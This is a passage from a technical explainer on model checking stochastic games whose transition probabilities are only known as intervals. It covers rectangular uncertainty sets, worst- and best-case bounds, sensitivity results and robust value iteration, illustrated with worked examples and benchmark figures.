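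(0.5 + x)(0.75 − x) = 0.375 + 0.25x − x²

This is 0.375 at x = 0, rises to about 0.391 at x = 0.125, and falls back to 0.375 at x = 0.25, so A can guarantee 0.375. A larger x makes the second step riskier, but it makes the first step safer by enough to compensate.

An analysis with independent intervals loses this compensation. Each probability still ranges from 0.5 to 0.75, but nature can now choose the lower end of both, so the guarantee drops by a third, to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The order of the quantifiers does not cause this difference, since treating is A's best action for every x.

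Dependencies within a single distribution cause no such problem. *Polytopal Stochastic Games* (Castro and D'Argenio, 2025) describes a robot that crosses a field while a second robot tries to catch it. On each patch of ground, a robot may slide left, right, forwards or backwards instead of moving as commanded. The range of possible probabilities is wider on poor ground, and a slope to the right limits the probability of sliding left relative to that of sliding right. These constraints are written as linear inequalities, and they are more informative than a separate interval for each direction. The set of possible models is still rectangular, because the constraints on one patch do not affect any other.

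Rectangular sets are popular mainly because a model checker can find the worst probabilities for one state and joint action at a time. With arbitrary dependencies, even evaluating a given strategy can be NP-hard. Rectangular sets are also a safe default because any uncertainty set fits inside a rectangular one. The guarantee of 0.25 is therefore also valid for the river with a shared x, though weaker than necessary. But if an engineer assumes a shared x when the two probabilities vary separately, the guarantee of 0.375 may be false.

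### Probabilities that change during a run

Nature can choose the probabilities once, before the run starts, or again at every visit to a state. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) calls these static and dynamic uncertainty. Static uncertainty describes estimation error, where the river has one true probability of improving that nobody knows exactly. Dynamic uncertainty describes probabilities that change, for example with the weather. The intervals must then cover every value that may occur, which a confidence interval computed from past data does not ensure.

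When probabilities can change, a common cause no longer improves the agent's guarantee. If x can take a new value at each step, nature can set it to 0 while the water is normal and to 0.25 once the water is high, which lowers A's guarantee from 0.375 to 0.25, the same as with independent intervals. Grand-Clément proves that, for a single agent with a memoryless strategy, nature can always do as much harm as if all states varied independently, provided it chooses again after seeing the current state. If it also sees the agent's action, dependencies between actions in the same state no longer help the agent either.

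In the example with actions a and b, a nature that sees the action can set x after the coin lands, choosing 0.4 if the agent plays a and 0.6 if it plays b. Tossing the coin then guarantees only 0.4. Suilen and colleagues give a similar example in which the agent's expected reward is 75 if nature chooses without seeing the action and 55 if nature sees it. An unknown constant does not change with a coin toss, so the higher figure is the right one for estimation error.

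If the probabilities stay fixed, the agent may also be able to learn them. Grand-Clément's example has the same two actions, but now either a always succeeds and b never does, or the reverse. Over 100 rounds, an agent that chooses by coin toss every time succeeds 50 times on average. An agent that chooses by coin toss only in the first round, sees whether the action succeeded, and then keeps to the action that works succeeds 99.5 times on average. If the probabilities can change in every round, past results don't help the agent, and no strategy can guarantee more than 50 successes on average.

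Learning does not raise the guarantee if x can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, because x may be exactly 0.5, in which case there is nothing to learn. If x were 0.6, an agent that favours the action with the better record would succeed more than half the time, but a worst-case figure does not reflect this advantage. Two strategies with the same robust value can therefore perform quite differently in practice.

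For interval models, engineers often don't need to decide between fixed and changing probabilities. If the agent's strategy is memoryless and the goal has no time limit, the most harmful probabilities in a given state are the same at every visit, so nature can't do more harm by changing them. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) attributes this result for single agents to a 2005 paper by Iyengar, and *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the distinction doesn't matter for a large class of models. In concurrent interval games, too, nature has an optimal strategy that uses the same probabilities at every visit, as He and Parker show.

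Goals with a time limit are an exception. The most harmful probabilities can then depend on how many steps remain, so He and Parker let nature take the step count into account. If a system's probabilities are in fact constant, the resulting guarantee is still valid but may be lower than necessary. This is because a nature that can change the probabilities between steps can also keep them fixed, so allowing changes can lower the value but not raise it.

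### Lower and upper bounds

So far, nature has chosen the probabilities that are worst for the coalition, which gives a lower bound. If nature instead chooses the best ones, the same calculation gives an upper bound. The opponents play against the coalition in both cases. If the uncertainty set contains the true model, the value of the real game lies between the two bounds.

For the river record of 50 improvements in 100 steps, A's value for high water at the next step lies between 0.398 and 0.602. A requirement of 0.39 is therefore proved, and a requirement of 0.65 is refuted, because A could not meet it in any model in the set. The data do not settle a requirement of 0.5, because A can meet it in some of the models but not in others.

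A tool that computes only the lower bound would report that the robust guarantee of 0.5 fails. The upper bound is also needed to tell whether the goal is out of reach or there is too little data. In the first case the engineer has to change the system or the goal, but in the second, collecting more data may be enough.

An upper bound does not guarantee that the agent can achieve that probability, though. Action a succeeds with probability 0.6 under a helpful nature, but its true success probability may be only 0.4.

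Castro and D'Argenio study both versions for turn-based games and call them adversarial and controllable. They prove that the game has a well-defined value in both cases, so the result does not depend on which player commits to a strategy first. They consider the controllable version realistic when the uncertainty is about what one player can do and the opponent is the one who lacks the information. An example would be a defender whose exact capabilities are unknown to an attacker.

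With more than two sides, "hostile" needs a further definition, because probabilities that are bad for one agent may be good for another. For such games, He and Parker let nature minimise the players' total payoff. They chose not to let a player control the uncertainty, partly because that could favour one player over the others.

### The charge of pessimism

The most common objection to robust guarantees is that they are too pessimistic. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) says that researchers developed weaker forms of rectangularity because fully independent sets can lead to overly conservative strategies.

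The pessimism builds up over successive steps. Suppose a vehicle has to pass twenty junctions, and engineers estimate from 1,500 separate trials at each that it passes safely with probability 0.99. The estimated probability of passing all twenty safely is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. For 95% confidence that all twenty intervals contain the true probabilities, each has to extend down to about 0.982, which gives a robust value of 0.982²⁰ ≈ 0.70.

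The true value could be as low as the robust value of 0.70 only if the estimates were too high by about three standard errors on average across all twenty junctions, but errors from separate trials tend to cancel out. The estimate for the whole route would be within about 0.02 of the truth for 95% of possible data sets, so analyzing the whole route would support a guarantee of about 0.80. The 95% confidence level for the robust value is only a lower limit, and the actual confidence is far higher.

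One reply is to use uncertainty sets that exclude implausible combinations. In the river example, the shared parameter does this by describing a known common cause. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) proposes limiting the number of states whose probabilities can deviate from their nominal values, which requires less knowledge. In the river example, the nominal probability of high water after both of the next two steps is 0.375. With a margin of 0.05, the guarantee is 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.315 if both states can deviate and 0.45 × 0.75 ≈ 0.338 if only one can. The limit can range from zero states, which ignores the uncertainty, to all of them. However, the engineer has to justify the choice, and small sampling errors normally affect all the estimates at once, so a strict limit suits rare disruptions better than estimation error.

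More data also helps, because narrower intervals limit how unfavourable the transition probabilities can be. In the same river example, halving the margin from 0.05 to 0.025 raises the guarantee from 0.315 to about 0.344, closing roughly half of the gap to the nominal value. This takes about four times as many observations. More data helps only if the uncertainty comes from a small sample, not from changing probabilities or an incomplete model.

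Engineers can also report the upper bound next to the lower one. For the twenty junctions, the intervals allow any value from 0.70 to 0.96. Reporting both bounds does not strengthen the guarantee, but it shows readers that the 0.70 reflects the width of the intervals and not a known weakness of the vehicle.

The last response is to average over the possible models instead of using the worst case, weighting each model by how plausible it is given the data. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* notes that if the environment picks the probabilities at random, the model reduces to an ordinary MDP. The checker merges the random choice of probabilities and the random choice of the next state into one step.

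For the river, suppose every x between 0 and 0.25 is equally plausible. If a new x is drawn independently at each step, the average chance of high water after both of the next two steps is 0.625 × 0.625 ≈ 0.391. If x is unknown but constant, the chance is the average of (0.5 + x)(0.75 − x), about 0.385, so replacing each probability with its mean slightly overstates the result in this example. When x is constant, the agent can also learn about it from observations. Suilen and colleagues describe how to turn a finite set of candidate models into a partially observable MDP whose hidden state includes which model is true. Such problems are much harder to solve than ordinary MDPs.

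Averaging also hides the worst case. If all values of x between 0.4 and 0.6 are equally plausible, action a has an average success probability of 0.5, the same as the coin. But the coin's success probability is known to be 0.5, while action a's may be as low as 0.4. Comparing averages is reasonable for an operator who faces many unrelated tasks, each with its own x. It is less reasonable for a manufacturer whose vehicles all share the same unknown x, because a bad value would affect every vehicle.

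A compromise is a bound that the true value exceeds with, say, 95% probability given the data. For the twenty junctions, this bound would be about 0.80 with a prior that has little influence on the result. It avoids assuming the unlikely case in which every estimate is wrong in the same direction, and it still limits the risk that all vehicles share. However, the analysis needs a prior and has to consider all the probabilities together, so the checker can no longer work through the model one state at a time.

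## How an error in a probability changes the verified value

The effect of a given error depends on the goal. In the river example, a margin of 0.05 lowered company A's guarantee by 0.05 for high water in the next step, and by 0.06 for high water after both of the next two steps. When the number of steps is fixed, engineers can calculate an upper limit on the effect before they collect any data. Without a time limit, an arbitrarily small error can change the value from 0 to 1.

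### Goals with a time limit

Suppose all agents have fixed their strategies, and let Δ be the largest L1 distance between a transition distribution in the true model and its estimate in the nominal model.

Both models start in the same state, so after one step their probabilities for the current state differ by at most Δ in L1 distance. Each later step adds at most another Δ because the models' transition probabilities differ. The existing distance cannot grow otherwise, because applying the same transition probabilities to two distributions never moves them further apart. After h steps, the distance is therefore at most hΔ.

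If an agent earns between −R_max and R_max in each step, its expected reward at step h is off by at most R_max · hΔ. Over H steps, numbered 0 to H − 1, the errors add up to

R_max · Δ · (0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) ≤ ½ · R_max · H² · Δ

This bound, which He and Parker use in their work on learning concurrent games, holds for every combination of strategies, so it also limits the change in a game's value. A coalition that keeps its best strategy from the nominal model does at most this much worse in the true model than in the nominal one, and the same is true of its opponents.

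Their learning algorithm stops collecting data once the bound is at most ε/4. The factor of four covers two players, each of whose expected rewards can differ by twice the bound between two models in the uncertainty set. With R_max = 1, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the rule requires 50Δ ≤ 0.025, so Δ can be at most 0.0005. For a game with four states and an error probability of 0.01, Weissman's inequality then gives

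n = 2 · ln((2⁴ − 2)/0.01) / 0.0005² ≈ 58 million

visits to one joint action in one state. If the error probability also has to cover four joint actions in every state and all possible sample counts, the number rises to about 400 million. Doubling the horizon multiplies it by roughly sixteen, because Δ has to shrink by a factor of four and n grows as 1/Δ².

The actual errors were much smaller than the rule allows. In six test cases with ε = 0.1, He and Parker's robust value was within about 0.003 of the true value. In another experiment, the number of samples grew almost exactly as the fourth power of H, but this follows from the stopping rule and does not show that the games needed so much data.

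The formula's error bound is very loose for the vehicle with twenty junctions. The estimated probability of passing each junction is 0.99, and the intervals extend down to 0.982. The probabilities of passing and failing can therefore each be off by 0.008, which makes Δ = 0.016. The formula then gives an error bound of ½ · 20² · 0.016 = 3.2, although two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Solving the model with the intervals gave a probability of 0.70 instead of 0.82, a difference of 0.12.

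Most of the slack arises because the formula is meant for rewards, where one early mistake can affect the reward in every later step. For the probability of reaching a target within H steps, only the final outcome matters. The probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most half their L1 distance, so the error is at most ½ · H · Δ, or 0.16 for the junctions. The rest of the slack arises because a vehicle that fails at one junction never reaches the next, so errors in the next junction's probabilities don't affect it.

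An error in a transition shifts probability from one next state to another, and the loss is proportional to the difference between their values, so the error has no effect if the two states are equally good. Solving the game over the actual uncertainty set accounts for these differences and for the width of each interval. The advance formula instead assumes the largest error and the largest loss everywhere. It is still useful for planning because it needs no data, and it also proves that a finite number of samples is always enough. Once the data exist, there is little reason to report the formula's error instead of the robust value.

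### Goals without a time limit

As H grows, the formula's error limit grows without bound, so unlimited horizons need a different analysis. Consider a state that leads to success with probability p and to failure with probability q, and otherwise repeats. The probability v of eventual success satisfies

v = p + (1 − p − q) · v, and therefore v = p / (p + q)

If the estimates of p and q are equal, v is 0.5. The same absolute error of 0.005 in each can then have very different effects:

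| Estimate of p and q | Relative error | Range of v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 0.492 to 0.508 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.475 to 0.525 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 0.25 to 0.75 |

In the last row, the system stays in the state for 50 steps on average, and the same error affects every step. The outcome depends on the ratio of p to q, so the effect of an error depends on its relative size.

The choice of interval matters more for rare transitions. The width of Hoeffding's interval does not depend on the estimate, so an accuracy of ±0.005 at 95% confidence always requires about 74,000 samples. Clopper–Pearson requires only about 2,300 for the same accuracy and confidence when the estimate is 0.01.

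Rewriting the model so that v is estimated directly can narrow the interval further. With p = q = 0.01, about 46 of 2,300 steps would leave the state, half of them to success. Those 46 exits give an interval for v from about 0.35 to 0.65, compared with 0.25 to 0.75 from separate intervals for p and q. This works if the agents behave the same way at every repetition.

He and Parker extend their formula to unlimited horizons by replacing H with an effective horizon of at most |S|/p_T, where |S| is the number of states and p_T is the lowest probability, over all starting states, of reaching the target within |S| steps. They assume that some strategy reaches the target with certainty from every state, which rules out final failures like the one above. With four states and p_T = 0.01, the effective horizon could be 400. The formula would then require about 2.6 million times as many visits as it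 does with H = 10.

A bound based on relative error comes from Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*. Two games are structurally equivalent if they have the same states, actions and support and differ only in the sizes of their non-zero probabilities. For each transition, divide the larger of its two probabilities by the smaller. The ratio distance d is the largest of these quotients minus 1. For every starting state, the values v₁ and v₂ of the two games satisfy

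|v₁ − v₂| ≤ (1 + d)^(2|S|) − 1

The theorem covers concurrent games and all parity objectives, which include reaching a target, staying safe forever and visiting a state infinitely often.

The bound holds because, once the agents have fixed memoryless strategies, the probability of ending in a particular state is always a fraction like p/(p + q). Its numerator and denominator are sums of products of at most |S| transition probabilities, with no subtraction. If each probability changes by a factor of at most 1 + d, each product changes by a factor of at most (1 + d)^|S|, and so do the sums. The fraction can therefore change by a factor of at most (1 + d)^(2|S|). Chatterjee applies this to discounted games, in which later steps count less and both players have optimal memoryless strategies. The bound does not depend on the discount, so it still holds in the limit of no discounting.

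Chatterjee also states the bound in terms of absolute error, replacing d with a/η, where a is the largest absolute difference and η is the smallest non-zero probability in the first game. This is not quite right, because a/η can be smaller than d. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.005, the ratio distance d is 1, but a/η is only 0.5. The paper's appendix uses a/(η − a), which correctly gives 1.

The bound is often too loose to use directly. In the success-or-failure example, a relative error of 1% changes v by 0.005, while the bound is about 0.06. For the bound to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 in the value of a game with 60 states, every probability would need a relative error below 0.08%.

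However, any general bound must grow with the number of states. Chatterjee describes a walk along a line of 2n + 1 states that starts in the middle and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches an end. Changing the probabilities to 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε raises the chance of ending on the favoured side from 0.5 to about 0.5 + nε when ε is small. With 101 states and ε = 0.01, the chance rises to 0.88, though each probability changed by only 2%.

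For turn-based games, a second theorem covers strategies as well as values. If every probability is off by at most

β = (η/2) · ((1 + ε/2)^(1/(2|S|)) − 1)

then every deterministic memoryless strategy that is optimal in the nominal game is within ε of optimal in the true one, provided the support is the same. This is reassuring in principle, because it means that a strategy computed from good enough estimates will work. But for 60 states, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, "good enough" means an error of about two millionths. Estimating one probability that accurately with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 450 billion samples.

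*Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) lists as an open question whether approximately optimal strategies for general stochastic games stay effective when the transition probabilities change slightly.

### When a transition may be impossible

All these results for unlimited horizons require a fixed support. Solan (2000) proved an earlier result in *Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games* about the undiscounted value, which measures the long-run average reward. If a sequence of transition functions converges to q, and each has the same support as q, the values of the corresponding games converge to the value under q. Reaching a target is a special case in which the game stays in the target and the reward is 1 in every step from then on.

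The theorem fails without the condition on the support. Solan's counterexample has a state s with payoff 0 and a state t with payoff 1, and neither player has any choice. If the game moves from s to t with probability 1/n, it eventually reaches t and stays there, so the value is 1 for every n. In the limit, the move has probability 0 and the value is 0. Discounted values do not jump, because a payoff in the distant future has almost no weight.

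The exact condition is slightly weaker and excludes only new transitions between different states, so a small new probability of staying in the same state is harmless. Attia, Oliu-Barton and Saona (2024) cite this version of Solan's theorem, from 2003, in *Marginal Values of a Stochastic Game*.

Attia and colleagues also calculate how fast the value changes for small errors of a given kind. One of their examples is the Big Match, in which player 1 tries to match player 2's choice of left or right and earns 1 for a match. If player 1 chooses left, the payoff of that round repeats forever. The value is 0.5. Suppose that after a match on left, the game instead continues as before with probability 0.04. The value then falls by about 0.04/8 = 0.005. If the game is equally likely to continue after player 1 chooses left and fails to match, the two effects cancel. Such a derivative is much more precise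 than a general bound, but it describes only small errors around one model and gives no guarantee for a whole uncertainty set.

The jump in Solan's example matters for estimated models. Suppose an agent can repeat an attempt forever, and the data put its success probability between 0 and 0.1. About 30 failures without a success would give such an interval at 95% confidence. The worst case is then a success probability of 0, so the robust value is 0. Any positive lower end raises it to 1:

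| Lower end of the interval | Guarantee without a time limit | Guarantee within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99996 |

The values in the last column change gradually, so a time limit removes the jump. The limit also shows that a guaranteed success may take 100,000 attempts on average.

Whether an interval includes 0 depends partly on the statistical method. For a transition that occurs in 1% of samples, the lower end of Hoeffding's interval stays at 0 until there are about 18,400 samples. The lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is positive as soon as the transition has occurred once, which is reasonable because a transition that has occurred must be possible, unless it was recorded wrongly.

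Leaving a rare transition out of the model can change the verified value from 0 to 1. If a vehicle has completed 1,000 steps without a crash, the interval for the probability of a crash in one step runs from 0 to about 0.003. The nominal model contains no crash, so it gives a probability of 1 for staying safe forever. The robust value is 0, and more safe steps cannot raise it, because the upper end of the interval never reaches 0. For staying safe over the next 100 steps, the robust value is about 0.74, and 10,000 safe steps in the data would raise it to 0.97.

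Many algorithms avoid this difficulty by assuming that the support is known. He and Parker's learning algorithm does this, and its implementation gives every possible transition a probability of at least 0.00001. In their interval games, the probability of every possible transition needs a positive lower bound. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* makes a similar assumption in its proofs for long-run average rewards. With a fixed support, nature cannot change which groups of states a run can stay in forever, so the value does not jump.

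Assuming He and Parker's minimum of 0.00001 changes the robust value of the repeated attempt from 0 to 1 with the same data. The value of 1 is correct if the engineers have another reason to believe that the attempt can succeed. Otherwise, the guarantee comes from a number chosen for computational convenience.

Chatterjee defends the assumption by arguing that engineers typically know which variables of a system can change in a given state, even if they do not know the probabilities. This is plausible for a communication protocol in which a message either arrives or gets lost, but less so for a vehicle on a public road, where the missing transitions may be accidents that nobody thought of.

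Some conclusions hold even if we don't know exactly which transitions are possible. Berthon and colleagues use fixed margins, which can make new transitions possible. With a margin below 0.25, company A can still eventually make the river's water high with probability 1, because the chances of improvement stay above 0.

When a result depends on an unseen transition, engineers can add a time limit or use the system's design to justify treating the transition as impossible. They can also assume a minimum size for every non-zero probability, which allows sampling to rule out unseen transitions with a stated confidence. For example, if no possible transition has a probability below 0.01, a possible crash has at most a 5% chance of not appearing in 300 samples.

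## Computing the worst case when agents are opponents

With exact probabilities, a model checker solves one small table per state and repeats this until the values settle. For interval games, it must first calculate what each joint action is worth under the worst probabilities the intervals allow. He and Parker added this step to PRISM-games in January 2026, for games between a coalition and one opponent, which may be a merged group of agents.

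### The robust Bellman equation

Suppose the coalition wants to reach a target, and let v(s) be the robust value of state s. In a target state v(s) = 1. In every other state

v(s) = max over α, min over b, of Σₐ α(a) · w(s, a, b)

w(s, a, b) = min over p, of Σₛ′ p(s′) · v(s′)

As before, α is a probability distribution over the coalition's actions a, and b is an action of the opponent. The new quantity w(s, a, b) is the value of the joint action (a, b) in state s under the worst distribution p over next states that the intervals allow. If the coalition collects rewards, w also includes the reward for the joint action.

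The equation contains two nested problems. Nature's inner problem is to find the worst p for each joint action, and the players' outer problem is to solve the matrix game whose payoffs are the resulting numbers w. The checker can solve them separately because the uncertainty set is rectangular, so the worst distribution for a joint action depends only on the values of the next states.

### Nature's inner problem

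Suppose a joint action has three possible next states, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the coalition:

| Value of next state | Interval | Worst probabilities | Best probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Worth of the joint action | | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Nature first assigns every next state the lower end of its probability interval. These add up to 0.6, so 0.4 is left to distribute. Nature gives as much of it as possible to the state with the lowest value, raising its probability from 0.1 to its maximum of 0.4. The remaining 0.1 goes to the state with the next lowest value, which rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The joint action is then worth 0.2 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.4.

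This greedy method finds the true minimum because, under any other allowed distribution, nature could still lower the average by moving some probability from a better state to a worse one. The main work is sorting the next states by value, so the method is fast even when there are many. Sorting them in the opposite order gives the best case, 0.7, which a checker needs for the upper bound.

### The players' outer problem

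After solving the inner problem for every joint action, the checker has an ordinary table. Suppose the other three joint actions in this state are worth 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3:

| | Opponent's action 1 | Opponent's action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition's action 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Coalition's action 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The coalition can guarantee 0.4 by always playing action 1, or 0.3 by always playing action 2. If it plays action 1 with probability q, it gets 0.8 − 0.4q against the opponent's action 1 and 0.3 + 0.4q against action 2. The two are equal at q = 0.625, which guarantees the coalition 0.55. The opponent can hold the coalition to 0.55 by choosing each action with probability 0.5, so 0.55 is the value of the table and the new value of the state. With the best transition probabilities for the first joint action, its entry and the value of the table would both be 0.7.

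The algorithm is value iteration that performs these two steps for every state in every round and fixes the value at 0 wherever the target is unreachable. In the river example, suppose every probability strictly between 0 and 1 may be off by 0.05, and company A wants the water to be high at some point. Starting from normal water, the successive values are 0.45, 0.45, 0.500 and 0.539, compared with 0.5, 0.5, 0.563 and 0.609 for the exact model. Both sequences approach 1.

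If the goal has a limit of k steps, the algorithm runs for k rounds and the result is exact apart from rounding. The worst-case probabilities can change from round to round. Suppose a state leads to x or y, each with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. From x, the coalition reaches the target in the next step with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails. From y, it always reaches the target but needs two steps. With two steps left in the first state, going through y takes too long, so the worst case has y at probability 0.6 and the coalition can guarantee only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. With three steps left, y guarantees success, so the worst case has x at probability 0.6 and the coalition can guarantee 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7.

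### Nature as an ally of the opponent

To prove the algorithm correct, He and Parker turn the interval game into an ordinary concurrent game by adding an intermediate state for each pair of a state and a joint action. When the players choose their actions, the game moves to the matching intermediate state. There the opponent, now also acting for nature, picks a distribution that the intervals allow, and the next state is drawn from it. The opponent can take over nature's role without changing the result because, in the worst case, nature also acts against the coalition.

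The new game has the same value as the original interval game. Each run of the interval game corresponds to one run of the new game, with an extra intermediate state in each step. If nature makes the same choices in both games, the two runs have the same probability. The intermediate states have no reward and are not targets, so they don't affect the outcome.

An interval allows infinitely many distributions, but the opponent only needs to consider a finite number of them. The allowed distributions form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, and the coalition's expected value is lowest at one of the corners. In the example with three next states, the polytope has six corners, and the joint action's expected value at each is between 0.4 and 0.7. The greedy method finds the worst corner without checking the others.

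This matters for larger models because the number of corners can grow exponentially (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*). If an action has 21 possible next states, each with a probability between 0.5/21 and 1.5/21, the polytope has about 3.9 million corners. He and Parker therefore use the larger game only in their proofs, and their program never builds it.

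The reduction also settles whether nature should choose before or after the players. With σ for the coalition's strategy, τ for the opponents' strategies and P for the transition probabilities, He and Parker prove that

sup over σ, inf over τ, inf over P, of Pr(goal | σ, τ, P) = inf over P, sup over σ, inf over τ, of Pr(goal | σ, τ, P)

On the left, nature chooses the transition probabilities in response to the players' strategies. On the right, it chooses them first, so the coalition can adapt its strategy to them.

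A single table shows why the two sides agree. If nature moves last, it sees the joint action and makes the corresponding entry as low as it can. If it moves first, it must fix all the entries in advance, but lowering an entry never raises the value of a table, so it minimizes every entry and the players face the same table. This argument needs rectangularity, since otherwise lowering one entry may raise another. The theorem saves a lot of computation because the checker solves the inner problem once per joint action in each round instead of once for every pair of strategies.

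He and Parker also state that each player has an optimal memoryless strategy when there is no time limit. This is not always true for a player who wants to reach a target. The snowball game is an interval game in which every interval has width 0, and its value is 1, but no single strategy achieves that value. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025) note in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* that only the player who wants to avoid the target always has an optimal strategy.

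The values remain correct, since they are defined by what the players can approach, but a strategy read off from the last round may not achieve them. If the computed value of the snowball game is 0.999, the optimal strategy in the table is to run with a probability of about 0.001, which guarantees 0.999. If rounding pushes the value to exactly 1, "always hide" also counts as optimal in the table, even though it never gets the player home against an opponent who always waits.

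### Turn-based games with more general constraints

Castro and D'Argenio use the same idea for turn-based games. In their game with two robots on rough ground, the first robot announces its move, and its opponent then picks the probabilities of sliding in each direction. The announcement corresponds to He and Parker's intermediate state.

In this game, each patch of ground has a slope between −1 and 1 and a quality score between 0 and 0.5, where 0 means no uncertainty. With a score of 0.1 and a slope of 0.2 to the right, the probability of sliding left must be between 0.72 and 0.89 times the probability of sliding right. The greedy method no longer works, because raising one probability may force another to rise. A checker can instead solve a small linear program for each action or, as Castro and D'Argenio do, compare all the corners of the set of allowed distributions.

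Castro and D'Argenio prove that both players have deterministic, memoryless optimal strategies for reaching a target and for several kinds of reward, as in turn-based games with exact probabilities. In each state, the player who moves picks one action, and whoever controls the uncertainty picks one corner of the set of possible transition probabilities.

They also show that deciding whether the value reaches a given bound is in both NP and coNP, as it is for turn-based games with exact probabilities, so either answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. To prove that a player can achieve some value, it is enough to give that player's strategy. Fixing the strategy leaves a problem with a single decision-maker, which can be solved in polynomial time. The result holds even if the polytopes have exponentially many corners, since a strategy specifies only one corner at a time.

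For concurrent games, Grobelna and colleagues give a weaker bound, polynomial space. The known polynomial-space method solves systems of polynomial inequalities and is impractical, so tools use value iteration.

### Run times and values on benchmarks

He and Parker tested their program on existing PRISM-games benchmarks. They replaced every transition probability strictly between 0 and 1 with an interval of ±ε around it. The margin ε was 0.01 in most cases and 1/257 in a model of Aloha, a protocol for sharing a radio channel. For goals that the coalition maximises, some of the results were:

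| Benchmark and goal | States | Value with exact probabilities | Value with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reaches its goal within 4 steps without a crash | 226 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| The same on a larger grid, within 8 steps | 3,970 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| The same on a still larger grid, within 12 steps | 20,450 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Radio user sends at least half of its messages despite jamming | 1,623 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
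| Two Aloha users deliver their messages before a deadline | 2,237,981 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Investor's expected profit over 36 months | 1,398,441 | 4.85 | 4.70 |

In the robot game, the loss is close to 0.01 per step, the same size as the margin, so a small error in each probability lowers the robot's guarantee by about a fifth over 12 steps. An engineer who needs the radio user to succeed with probability 0.75 would accept the exact model and reject the interval model. These margins are hypothetical rather than estimated from data, and ±0.01 is narrow compared with margins from real samples.

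The results for minimised costs need to be interpreted differently. A hostile nature should raise the cost a coalition can guarantee, but in He and Parker's extended tables every such cost falls or stays the same. For example, the robot's expected cost of reaching its goal drops from 4.55 to 4.39 in the smallest model and from 13.15 to 12.84 in the model with 20,450 states.

This is probably because the algorithm always chooses the probabilities that minimise the expected value, which hurts a player who maximises a reward but helps one who minimises a cost. The figure of 4.39 is therefore what the robot could guarantee under the most favourable probabilities, and the same applies to the intrusion-detection costs. To find a cost that the coalition can guarantee in every model, the checker would have to sort the next states in the opposite order, so that the states with the highest expected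 cost get as much probability as possible.

According to He and Parker, run times with interval probabilities stayed within a factor of two of those with exact probabilities, though one small jamming model slightly exceeded this, going from 1.39 to 2.94 seconds. The investor model with 1.4 million states took about 17 minutes instead of 14. In the largest Aloha model with a cost goal, the interval version was faster, at 71 minutes instead of 78, because the values settled in fewer rounds.

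The low overhead makes sense because the software already has to solve a linear program for every table, and nature's inner problem only adds some sorting. It also means that interval games have the same limits as exact ones. The number of actions affects running time more than the number of states does. A user-centric network model with about 105,000 states and up to 16 actions against 8 took roughly an hour, with or without intervals, while an Aloha model with 413,000 states took less than five minutes.

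The largest Aloha model has over two million states, but each side has only one action in almost all of them, so most of its tables have a single entry. The result shows that the program can handle a large state space, but it is weaker evidence about large games in which both sides have several actions in nearly every state. The network model is closer to that case, and its versions with about 295,000 and 715,000 states took more than three hours and more than ten hours, respectively.

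### Knowing when to stop

For goals without a time limit, He and Parker stop iterating when the values barely change between rounds. As in exact games, this stopping rule gives no bound on the error.

If the coalition maximises the probability of reaching a target, stopping early can make the checker miss a guarantee but not report a false one. The value computed after k rounds is the probability of reaching the target that the coalition can guarantee within k steps, so the robust value is at least that high, apart from rounding errors.

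The upper bound is less safe. It comes from the same procedure, but with nature helping the coalition, so it also rises from below and can be too low if the procedure stops early. The checker might then declare a requirement impossible when the coalition could meet it.

A sound rule needs a second sequence of values that approaches the answer from above. The checker can stop when the two sequences are within ε of each other. The obvious way to build this sequence is to start with 1 in every state that might reach the target, but the values can then get stuck. Grobelna and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a variant of the snowball game in which the ground is slippery. If the player runs while the opponent waits, the player gets home, stays in place or falls and loses, each with probability 1/3. If u is the current estimate of the player's chance of getting home, the table is:

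| | Opponent waits | Opponent throws |
|---|---|---|
| Player hides | u | 1 |
| Player runs | (1 + u)/3 | 0 |

The true value is 0.5. Starting from u = 0, the values rise through 0.25, 0.36, 0.41 and 0.45 towards 0.5. Starting from u = 1, hiding is worth 1 against both of the opponent's actions, so the value stays at 1 and the gap between the two calculations never falls below 0.5. The calculation from above assigns the value u to another round of hiding, even though a player who hides forever while the opponent waits never gets home.

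Such a trap arises wherever the players can jointly keep the game forever in the same group of states, called an end component. The algorithm avoids it by lowering the estimate to what the coalition can get by leaving the group. In the slippery game, when the opponent waits, the player can leave only by running, which is worth (1 + u)/3. Starting from u = 1, repeated updates give 0.67, 0.56 and 0.52, approaching the correct value of 0.5.

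Doing this for every concurrent game is difficult, because end components can contain smaller ones and the best way out may require both players to randomise. According to Grobelna and colleagues, two earlier attempts failed. One produced supposed upper bounds below the true value. The other, in *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019), does not converge in games with end components. Their 2025 method is the first sound one.

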